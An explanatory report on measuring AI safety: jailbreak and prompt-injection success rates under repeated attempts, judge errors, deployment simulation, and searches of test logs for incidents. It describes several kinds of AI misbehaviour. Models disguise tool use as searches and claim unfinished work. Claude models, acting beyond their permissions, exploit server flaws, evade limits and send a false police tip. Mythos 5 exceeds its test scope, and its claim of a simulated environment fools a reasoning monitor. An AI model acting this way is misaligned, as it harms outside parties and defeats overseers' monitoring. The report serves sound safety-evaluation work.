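Mathematical proof can cover inputs that no sample includes. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits $C$ whose output provably stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full network $G$ throughout a region $\mathcal{Z}$:

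$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z)\rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z}$$

The method joins the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and a verification program tries to prove that the two outputs can't differ by more than $\delta$. This is worst-case aggregation over infinitely many inputs. In experiments on image models, extremely small changes to an image broke circuits that had passed ordinary sampling tests. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different guarantee, that the discovered circuit would stay the same after a limited number of changes to the examples used to find it.

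The proofs of Hadad and colleagues apply to standard vision networks and cover small neighbourhoods around images the researchers chose. Such a proof would have revealed a failure on a slightly altered test image, but not the circuit's failure when somebody gives a necklace, unless the test already included necklaces.

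## Attack tests: counting one attempt, many attempts or the worst wording

An attacker deliberately looks for a model's worst inputs and can keep trying after a failure. Developers therefore attack their own models, or pay others to do it, and publish an *attack success rate*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this is usually the share of attack *goals* the testers met, such as getting a chatbot to help with a phishing website, rather than the share of attacks that succeeded. Testers may make one attempt at each goal or several hundred, and under the most common rule a single success is enough to count the goal as met.

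This rule applies worst-case aggregation to the attempts at each goal and then weights all the goals equally. If every attempt at a goal has the same probability $p$ of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of meeting the goal is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently has a $p=0.01$ chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt and 98% for 392. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives a figure of about 60% for 90 attempts. These percentages differ only because the number of attempts does, since the model is equally easy to break on each one.

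Testers can also make the rate fall as attempts increase. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal as met only if all $k$ attempts succeed, which has probability $p^k$. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, the goal has a 35% chance of counting as met after ten attempts. Under the usual rule, it would almost certainly count.

### A best-of-392 score against a single attempt

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on Llama 2 13B. The original study reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 and concluded that the first method was more effective. For that method, the testers had sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and a separate judge decided whether it counted as a success. For the other method, the testers had sampled one answer per goal.

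A method with the same chance of success on every goal would need only a 0.56% chance per attempt to score 0.89 in 392 attempts. The two published figures therefore can't show which method works better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival. A fairer test would have given the second method 392 attempts too, which was possible because it already generates 500 versions of each prompt.

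They then ran their own tests on two sizes of Llama 2, using 100 harmful prompts and generating 49 answers to each prompt at each setting for how randomly the model chooses its words. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings, but the best-of-49 rate climbed as randomness increased. With more randomness, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but even a small chance per attempt makes at least one success in 49 attempts much more likely.

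Suppose an attack always succeeds on 20 of 100 goals and never succeeds on the other 80. Its success rate is 20% whether it gets one attempt at each goal or 49. Now suppose it always succeeds on 16 goals, succeeds 5% of the time on 80 and never succeeds on four. The success rate with one attempt is still 20%, but the share of goals with at least one success in 49 attempts is about 90%.

A second study compared 17 jailbreaking methods, with about 50 attempts per goal, against a baseline of one attempt with the unmodified prompt. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline's success rate was 0.31. The best method scored 0.88, and most of the others scored below 0.6. When Chouldechova and colleagues also gave the unmodified prompts 50 attempts, with very random sampling, the success rate was 0.83. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the methods' apparent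 advantage over the baseline could have come from the extra attempts.

Some of the prompts behind the 0.83 figure were harmless, so it doesn't mean that the model gave dangerous answers to 83% of the prompts. The prompts came from the second study, and one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts in the political category against OpenAI's rules and found only one where answering would clearly break them.

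### When some goals are harder than others

The repeated-attempt formula overstates the number of goals met if testers apply it to an average of unequal probabilities. Extra attempts at an easy goal add little once one has succeeded, and goals that are nearly impossible stay unmet. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for this by assuming that the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. For a large number of attempts $N$, the share of goals still unmet is approximately

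$$1-\text{ASR}@N \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\text{ASR}@N$ is the attack success rate after $N$ attempts and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Each tenfold increase in attempts then divides the unmet share by the same amount, $10^{\alpha}$. With one shared probability the unmet share falls exponentially, which is far faster.

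The table shows the success rate for three sets of goals, each averaging 1% per attempt. The last two rows use the exact version of the beta formula.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every goal | 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| Moderately varied ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=99$) | 1% | 9% | 50% | 80% |
| Near zero for most goals, much higher for a few ($\alpha=0.1$, $\beta=9.9$) | 1% | 7% | 22% | 31% |

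Even an accurate single-attempt rate is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could do. Real results differ from the simple formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every goal had a 4.7% chance per attempt, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

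### Errors by the judge

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers as harmful. If these errors are independent, the model's measured attack success rate will be 1% for single attempts, about 40% for the best of 50 and 98% for the best of 392. In practice a judge's errors probably cluster on certain prompts, which would reduce the inflation.

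Even with a single attempt, a judge that is equally accurate on two models can make one look safer. The expected success rate is

$$E[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot a + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-a),$$

where $a$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two models both truly succeed half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. It misses more successes on one model and raises more false alarms on the other, so their expected rates are 46% and 60%.

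Choosing a different judge can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while ChatGPT as the judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

### Attempts and scenarios in system cards

Some developers now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic did this in September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1, with tests of *prompt injection*. In this type of attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task, such as an email. One test used a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks collected from public competitions.

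| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The models rank in the same order at every number of attempts, but a reader who saw only the first column might underestimate the risk from an attacker with 15 tries. At 15 attempts, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from a developer other than Anthropic, had a rate of 9.2%. Anthropic's models may have been at some disadvantage, because Gray Swan tested them without their dedicated defences against prompt injection, and Anthropic believes the other models may have had additional safeguards.

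For its coding, computer-use and browser tests, Anthropic reports both the success rate per attempt and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The coding and computer-use tests used an automated Gray Swan attacker optimised on the test scenarios. Gray Swan trained the first version of the coding attacker against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the new ones. The browser test reused attacks developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7. The figures below are for models that reason before answering. Except in the fifth row, they exclude the probes that Anthropic uses to detect hidden instructions.

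| Test and model | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Fable 5.1 | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 200 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Coding, Sonnet 5 | 200 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, Opus 5 | 200 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| The same, with probes | 200 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Computer use, Fable 5.1 | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
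| Computer use, Opus 5 | 200 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser, Fable 5.1 | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |

The results for the stronger coding attacker show how a count of scenarios can hide a real improvement. Anthropic's probes lowered the chance that a single attempt on Opus 5 would succeed from about 91% to 18%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario, so the count was 40 of 40 both with and without the probes. The probes do almost nothing against an attacker who has 200 tries and needs only one success, but the count hides how much they help against one who gets a single try.

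An average over all attempts can hide how unevenly the successes are spread. In the browser test, the attacker succeeded in 2.64% of attempts overall. All 29 successes came from ten of the 110 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded 29% of the time on average, and the other 100 had none. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, about 26 would have had at least one success.

In the computer-use test, which model looks safer depends on whether we count successful attempts or the scenarios in which they occurred. Fable 5.1 had two successful attempts across two scenarios, while Opus 5 had five, all in one scenario. Anthropic attributes the difference in attempts to noise, and a difference of one scenario is no stronger evidence.

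The 9.26% attack success rate published for Fable 5.1 in coding mostly measures the resistance of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A filter for cybersecurity content sent most requests to Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of those that got a valid response. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The published rate is still useful to customers, because they get the same mixture of models.

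### One hard target or many easy ones

Results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, depend on whether one counts attempts or goals. VentureBeat reports that attackers using the model's system through a graphical interface succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, the rate was zero even after 200 attempts.

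Anthropic's later computer-use test had 14 scenarios, and the two percentages for 200 attempts equal 11/14 and 8/14. If the earlier test also had 14 scenarios, each one counted for about seven percentage points, and in three of them all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

The software developer Willison (2026) described a public challenge in which people emailed an assistant running on Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. The test is large when counted by attempts, and it suggests a very low success rate for that group of attackers, but it covers only one goal.

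The assistant may have been unusually hard to attack, like the three scenarios in the other test where apparently no attack succeeded. Its instructions prohibited revealing credentials or following commands from emails. The attackers were also members of the public, whereas Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests use attackers optimised on the test scenarios. Testers would learn little about an assistant with different instructions and tools by sending more emails to this one.

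### The worst of eleven wordings

Wordings can be units too, even when nobody is attacking the model. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) took ordinary requests and had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, which people then checked and corrected. They scored each of seven models by how likely a judge was to prefer its answers to those of a GPT-4 model, with 50 meaning the two were equally good.

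| Model | Original wording | Average of eleven | Worst of eleven | Best of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.2 | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.6 | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 |

Gemma came first of the seven models on the average wording, and Llama came first on the worst. The 0.7-point gap between their scores on the worst wording is too small to mean much. The drop from the average to the worst wording is much larger, about 20 points for each model.

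But a score of 9.4 doesn't describe what a typical Llama user would experience. Cao and colleagues picked the worst wording separately for each request, so a user would have to use the worst of eleven phrasings every time to get that score. The lowest of eleven scores also tends to be low partly by chance, just as the worst-scoring of ten equally good categories looks worse than it is. Someone who phrases each request once, naturally, should expect a score closer to the average.

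Testers can't avoid the problem by trying the same list of bad wordings on every model. The three Llama models shared the same worst wording for only 2% of requests, and the two Gemma models for 13%. If each model's worst wording were random, these figures would be about 1% and 9%, so even closely related models shared a worst wording only slightly more often than chance.

More recent work has modestly improved scores on the worst wordings. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, found that a paraphrase's distance from the original, measured inside the model, was moderately correlated with the loss in performance (0.36). Training models to cope with artificial shifts of this kind in their internal representations raised the worst-wording score by 0.5 to 4 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Gains of that size would close only a small part of the gap that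 Cao and colleagues measured, although the two studies tested different models.

In attack tests, taking the worst wording can mean two different things. Suppose that three wordings each work on a different third of the goals. The best single wording then has a success rate of 33%, but an attacker who can choose a wording for each goal succeeds every time. In symbols, with $s_{gw}$ equal to 1 if wording $w$ works on goal $g$ and 0 if it doesn't, the two rates for $n$ goals are

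$$\max_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_{g} s_{gw} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{g} \max_w s_{gw}.$$

Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers have used the name "Top-1" for two different scores. The first is the success rate of the single template that works best across all requests. The second uses the best wording for each request, so it can never be lower than the first. The first score suits an attacker who shares one template with many people, and the second suits someone willing to look for a new wording each time.

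### How many attempts should count

The right number of attempts to count depends on what the attacker can do. For a casual user who gives up after one refusal, the relevant measure is the single-attempt rate, averaged over natural wordings. For someone who rephrases a request two or three times, $k$ should be slightly higher. Someone with a downloaded copy of a model can make thousands of attempts unnoticed, so the share of goals met after many attempts is more relevant.

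In prompt injection, the attacker usually can't watch the target. Anthropic argues that real attackers seldom know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But Anthropic also notes in its system card that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the agent reading each inbox had a 0.1% chance of following the hidden instructions, the attacker would compromise one agent on average without trying any target twice. The results wouldn't be independent, since an email that fools one agent is likely to fool similar agents.

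An attacker also has to recognise a success. A best-of-392 rate based on the judge's verdicts is realistic only if the attacker can pick out the one harmful answer from hundreds of refusals and useless replies. This mattered little in the case Chouldechova and colleagues studied, because letting a separate scoring model choose the answer lowered the success rate only modestly. It could matter more if the attacker wanted technical instructions and could not tell correct ones from plausible nonsense.

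Critics can fairly object that a tester can report almost any success rate by choosing $k$. With $p=0.01$ for every goal, a developer could correctly advertise a 1% success rate and a rival 98%, using different values of $k$. The choice can also change which model looks safer. Suppose attacks on model A always succeed for 10% of goals and never for the rest, while attacks on model B have a 2% chance on every goal. B has the lower success rate for up to five attempts, and A has the lower rate from six onwards. After 100 attempts, the rates are 10% for A and 87% for B.

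Fixing one standard $k$ would stop developers from choosing a flattering number, but it would still favour one of these models for no good reason. A curve showing the success rate at every $k$ would let readers see where the order changes. Developers could also publish the number of successes for each goal. If $c$ of $n$ independent attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $k$ of them includes a success is

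$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With two successes in 200 attempts, for example, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt and 9.8% for ten. Averaging this chance over all the goals gives the attack success rate for any $k$ up to 200, so readers could choose the $k$ that fits the attacker they are worried about.

This calculation doesn't work for attackers who learn from their failures, because their later attempts may be better than their earlier ones. For them, testers have to record when each goal was first met. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that two methods can use the same number of answers but very different amounts of computing, since some run additional models between attempts. Comparing methods at equal computing could therefore give a different result from comparing them at equal $k$.

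## Chat traffic: measured rates in ordinary use against hard prompts

Most people who use a chatbot aren't attacking it, so an attack success rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary conversations go wrong. A developer can measure that failure rate after release by grading a random sample of real conversations, but by then users have already received the bad answers. In 2026 OpenAI published *deployment simulation*, a way to estimate such rates before release. It samples real traffic at random, so its scores are weighted by frequency without anyone choosing the weights.

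### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
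3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Have a grading model with fixed instructions check each answer for every tracked behaviour.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The forecast for a behaviour is the share of regenerated answers that show it. With $N$ conversation openings $h_i$ drawn from the old model's traffic, and $X(h_i)$ for the new model's answer to each, the forecast for behaviour $c$ is

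$$\hat r_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_c\bigl(X(h_i)\bigr),$$

where $g_c$ is 1 if the grader finds the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The unit here is a single answer, so the estimand is the share of answers that go wrong, not the share of users who ever get a bad one. Long conversations also count for more than short ones, because they contain more messages to pick.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" version, which reasons before answering. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 behaviours, from hateful content to lying about a tool's results. They left out users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, business and API customers, the coding product Codex, and any conversation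 with an attached file, so all of that use has zero weight in the forecasts.

### Prompts that made earlier models fail

OpenAI's system cards have long reported a different kind of test, called *Challenging Prompts*, which also uses real user prompts but selects ones that had led a model to misbehave. This collects failures efficiently, since nearly all ordinary prompts produce none. But the selection gives rare situations a large but unknown weight, so the failure rate can't be converted into a rate in real use. The results for GPT-5.4 show how much the weight differs between categories.

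| Category | Unsafe answers on Challenging Prompts | Unsafe answers in real use, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

On the hard prompts, GPT-5.4 fails two and a half times as often on violence as on sexual content, but in ordinary use, failures on sexual content are eight times as common as failures on violence. The failure rate on hard prompts is about 1,200 times the rate in ordinary use for violence and about 60 times for sexual content, so no single correction would work for both.

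Selecting past failures can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each give 100 bad answers per million requests, but to different requests. A test built from the first model's failures would show that model failing every time and the other almost never. All four GPT-5 models scored 0.0% on the hard prompts for extremism, while the rate in real use went from 0.1 per 100,000 answers to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6.

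A model may also behave differently when it recognises a hand-written test, and reweighting can't fix this. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 guess whether conversations came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for the traditional test sets, which included coding tasks and tests for scheming. Challenging Prompts should be less affected, since they come from real users.

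### Forecasting whether a rate will rise or fall

Nine of the 20 behaviours have a matching set of Challenging Prompts, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. Each method predicted whether the rate in real use would go up or down.

| Changes in the real rate | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| At least 1.5-fold, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
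| Smaller than 1.5-fold | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

Three of the Challenging Prompts' six errors on large changes come from extremism, where a score of zero before and after counts as a wrong prediction. This is a weakness of the test, but without the extremism cases the gap between the two methods narrows to two cases out of ten. For small changes, neither method did much better than chance. When Williams and colleagues included the behaviours that have no Challenging Prompts, the simulation still predicted the direction of large changes correctly 84% of the time.

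Developers also want to know the rate itself. Across 60 pairs of a behaviour and a release, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so an actual rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7.

These figures are less impressive when compared with a forecast that takes much less work, which assumes that every rate will stay the same as under the previous model. Williams and colleagues published enough rates for GPT-5.4 to calculate how well both forecasts would have done.

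| Over the 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4 | Simulation | Assume no change |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with real rates (log scale) | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Median error | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Largest error | 21-fold | 5-fold |
| Behaviours where it was the better forecast | 11 | 9 |

The correlation is high for both because some behaviours are so much more common than others. Of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, 322 contained statements that its own reasoning indicated were untrue, and in 2.2 it wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. Any forecast that roughly separates the common behaviours from the rare ones will correlate well with the real rates.

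Before looking at the results, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change. Their test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real results, using the same logarithmic measure as METR's curve fitting, and averaged the scores over the 20 behaviours, with lower averages being better. The simulation's average was slightly worse than that of the no-change assumption (p = 0.66).

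This test works more like frequency weighting than uniform weighting, even though every behaviour counts once in the average. Forecasting half the true rate adds about a hundred times as much error for a behaviour that occurs 300 times per 100,000 answers as for one that occurs three times. Three behaviours (fabricated facts, lying about tools and one discussed below) account for 81% of the differences between the two forecasts, ignoring sign. Extremism accounts for 0.4%, although its real rate was several times what either method forecast. Leaving out fabricated facts alone would put the simulation ahead. An error in copying the old rate for that behaviour did put it ahead, though not by a statistically significant margin, until Williams and colleagues found and corrected the mistake.

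The simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It predicted the new rate more accurately than the old rate did for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. This counts in its favour, because developers most need to know about large changes. But they don't know in advance which rates will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to look bad when it is judged only on behaviours that did change.

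The simulation did better against Challenging Prompts. Williams and colleagues converted its scores into rates by fitting a line for each category to the results of three earlier models, and the simulation was closer for six of the nine categories (p = 0.047). They don't treat this as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they corrected an error in the fit after seeing the results.

### A behaviour 21 times as common as forecast

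The largest error concerned *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so the simulation predicted a steep fall when the rate in fact tripled. At a billion answers a day, the predicted rate would mean 17,000 cases daily and the real rate 352,000.

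Williams and colleagues looked for the cause of the forecast errors by running GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real traffic. A perfect copy of the product should reproduce the real behaviour rates on these openings. The simulation didn't do so for the worst forecasts, which points to differences between the simulation and the product rather than a change in what users were asking. With a perfect copy, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect that the main cause was a different system for generating answers, which they have since replaced. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from the same release that exposed the problem, and a forecast for a later model would be a better test.

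User traffic also affects the measured rates. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of the variation. The forecasts used conversations from a long period, and Williams and colleagues now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

Calculator hacking is also the method's main success. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, when nobody was tracking it. A later automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations found it, and would have done so if run before release. A fixed set of prompts collected from earlier failures had little chance of finding it. But this is a single, fairly common behaviour, so we can't infer much from it about how well the search would find a rare one.

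### Public conversations in place of private ones

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, the public collection that Yu and colleagues used to reweight harm categories. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last answer in 100,000 randomly chosen conversations. The average error was 2.44-fold, against 1.75-fold for recent private data. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would show a behaviour less often, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

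This result is better than one might expect, given that the WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and were with much older models. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat rates and real rates. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. An outside auditor could therefore use WildChat to tell a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 answers from one that occurs once in 100,000, but often could not tell whether a rate had doubled.

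For six behaviours linked to agents and tools, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as those for other behaviours. They also give an average error of only 3.6-fold for all eight misalignment behaviours, which include these six, so the two figures must use different kinds of average. A few extreme errors probably account for most of the larger figure. WildChat contains hardly any agent work, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages.

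Sheahan and Carroll then ranked models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each answer was misaligned in any way. For 11 of the models, they compared this ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception or undermining oversight. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

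Sheahan and Carroll offer two possible explanations. Ordinary chats may reveal how models behave when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common failures, such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals, which would hide the rare and serious failures Petri was designed to find. They don't know which explanation is right, but separate scores for the serious behaviours would help to settle it.

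### The limit of one in 200,000

OpenAI writes that its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. This limit matches the sample size for the GPT-5.4 forecasts, which started from about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations. A behaviour at that rate would appear in them once on average.

A sample expected to contain one case is too small to measure the rate reliably. There is a 37% chance that it contains none, and if it contains exactly one, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 8 million to one in 36,000. The behaviour has to occur about once in 67,000 answers to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. When no case appears, the formula that Williams and colleagues use to avoid forecasts of zero, $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$ for $K$ cases in $N$ answers, gives about one in 400,000, whether the behaviour truly occurs once in a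 million answers or never.

A behaviour at the limit of one in 200,000 would occur 5,000 times a day in a service that handles a billion messages daily. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm each case does, which the rate does not measure.

Williams and colleagues found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. They calculate that this rules out any new kind that occurs more than about once in 35,000 answers. At a billion answers a day, a kind just below that rate could happen more than 28,000 times daily. The calculation assumes that there are at most ten new kinds and that the search never misses one that appears ten or more times in the sample.

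For this reason, Williams and colleagues think stress tests are still necessary. Their example is a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it, but a tester who suspected the failure could write prompts to provoke it directly. Old conversations also don't help testers find dangers that come from something new, such as a tool that earlier models didn't have. OpenAI has kept both approaches, and its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra still reports results on challenging requests from real traffic and on attacks by human testers.

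The two approaches could be combined if testers kept track of the weights. Suppose 1% of conversations are of a risky kind, and the model fails in one in 10,000 of those and never fails elsewhere. The overall rate is one in a million, so 200,000 conversations drawn from all traffic would probably contain no failures. If the tester drew all 200,000 from the risky kind, about 20 would fail, and multiplying the measured rate by 1% would give the overall rate. Williams and colleagues propose this kind of sampling as future work. It requires knowing where failures are likely to be, and when a behaviour is too rare for even this sampling to catch, testers have to extrapolate from the cases they can measure.

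### Rare events found by searching records

Simulation is harder when an AI agent acts on outside systems. Letting an unreleased model use live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' replies. When that model had access to the original code and past tool replies, a detector picked its imitations over real ones 49.5% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean the detector couldn't tell them apart.

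Some of Anthropic's tests did use the live internet, with consequences that the company disclosed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
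- using link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing on 18 July, while it was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, more than ten weeks later (Novaknown, *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive*, 2026). A sample of chat traffic would have been very unlikely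 to include anything like it. Choosing webpages at random gives more weight to obscure situations, such as a page that asks for witnesses to a murder.

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of occasions on which one could have happened, and the choice of occasions can matter more than the count. One example is Anthropic's investigation of more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. TechSpot reports that a first review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, spanning six runs. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts that the first review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents, spanning seven runs, and nothing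 else as severe.

The table sets these counts beside two tests of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved. In the first, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines that test. For the second, Anthropic simulated the situation in which Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public repository.

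| Where the actions were counted | Runs with harmful or unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wide search of Anthropic's transcripts | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| First review of cybersecurity runs | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Mythos 5 in the simulated copy | Not stated | About 80% |

The four rows cover different models and different actions, so their rates don't all measure the same thing. But the first two count almost the same events, and their rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000 because the model had no opportunity to break into anything in most of the 481 million transcripts. The last two rows are the relevant ones for someone deciding whether to give Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with an open internet connection.

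A search of records can also undercount. Anthropic tested a monitor that checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Deployment simulation has the same weakness for behaviours such as deception, because its graders also rely on the model's written reasoning. If that reasoning misleads the grader, the forecast and the rate measured after release will both be too low but could still match.

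## Forecasting the worst query in a large deployment

A random sample of 1,000 queries will usually contain no example of a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers. If a tester records only whether each answer was harmful, all 1,000 results look the same. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure how close each query comes to causing a failure, then extrapolate from the closest ones to a much larger deployment.

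Their basic quantity is a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question:

$$p(x) = \Pr_{o \sim M(x)}\bigl[B(o) = 1\bigr]$$

Here $o$ is an answer that model $M$ samples for query $x$, and $B(o)$ is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply the next time. Each query here gets one answer, and the number of different queries grows, unlike in attack tests, which make many attempts at one goal.

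### Three summaries of the same risk

For a deployment of $n$ queries with elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, Jones and colleagues define three summaries:

- *Worst-query risk* is the largest elicitation probability, $\max_i p_i$.
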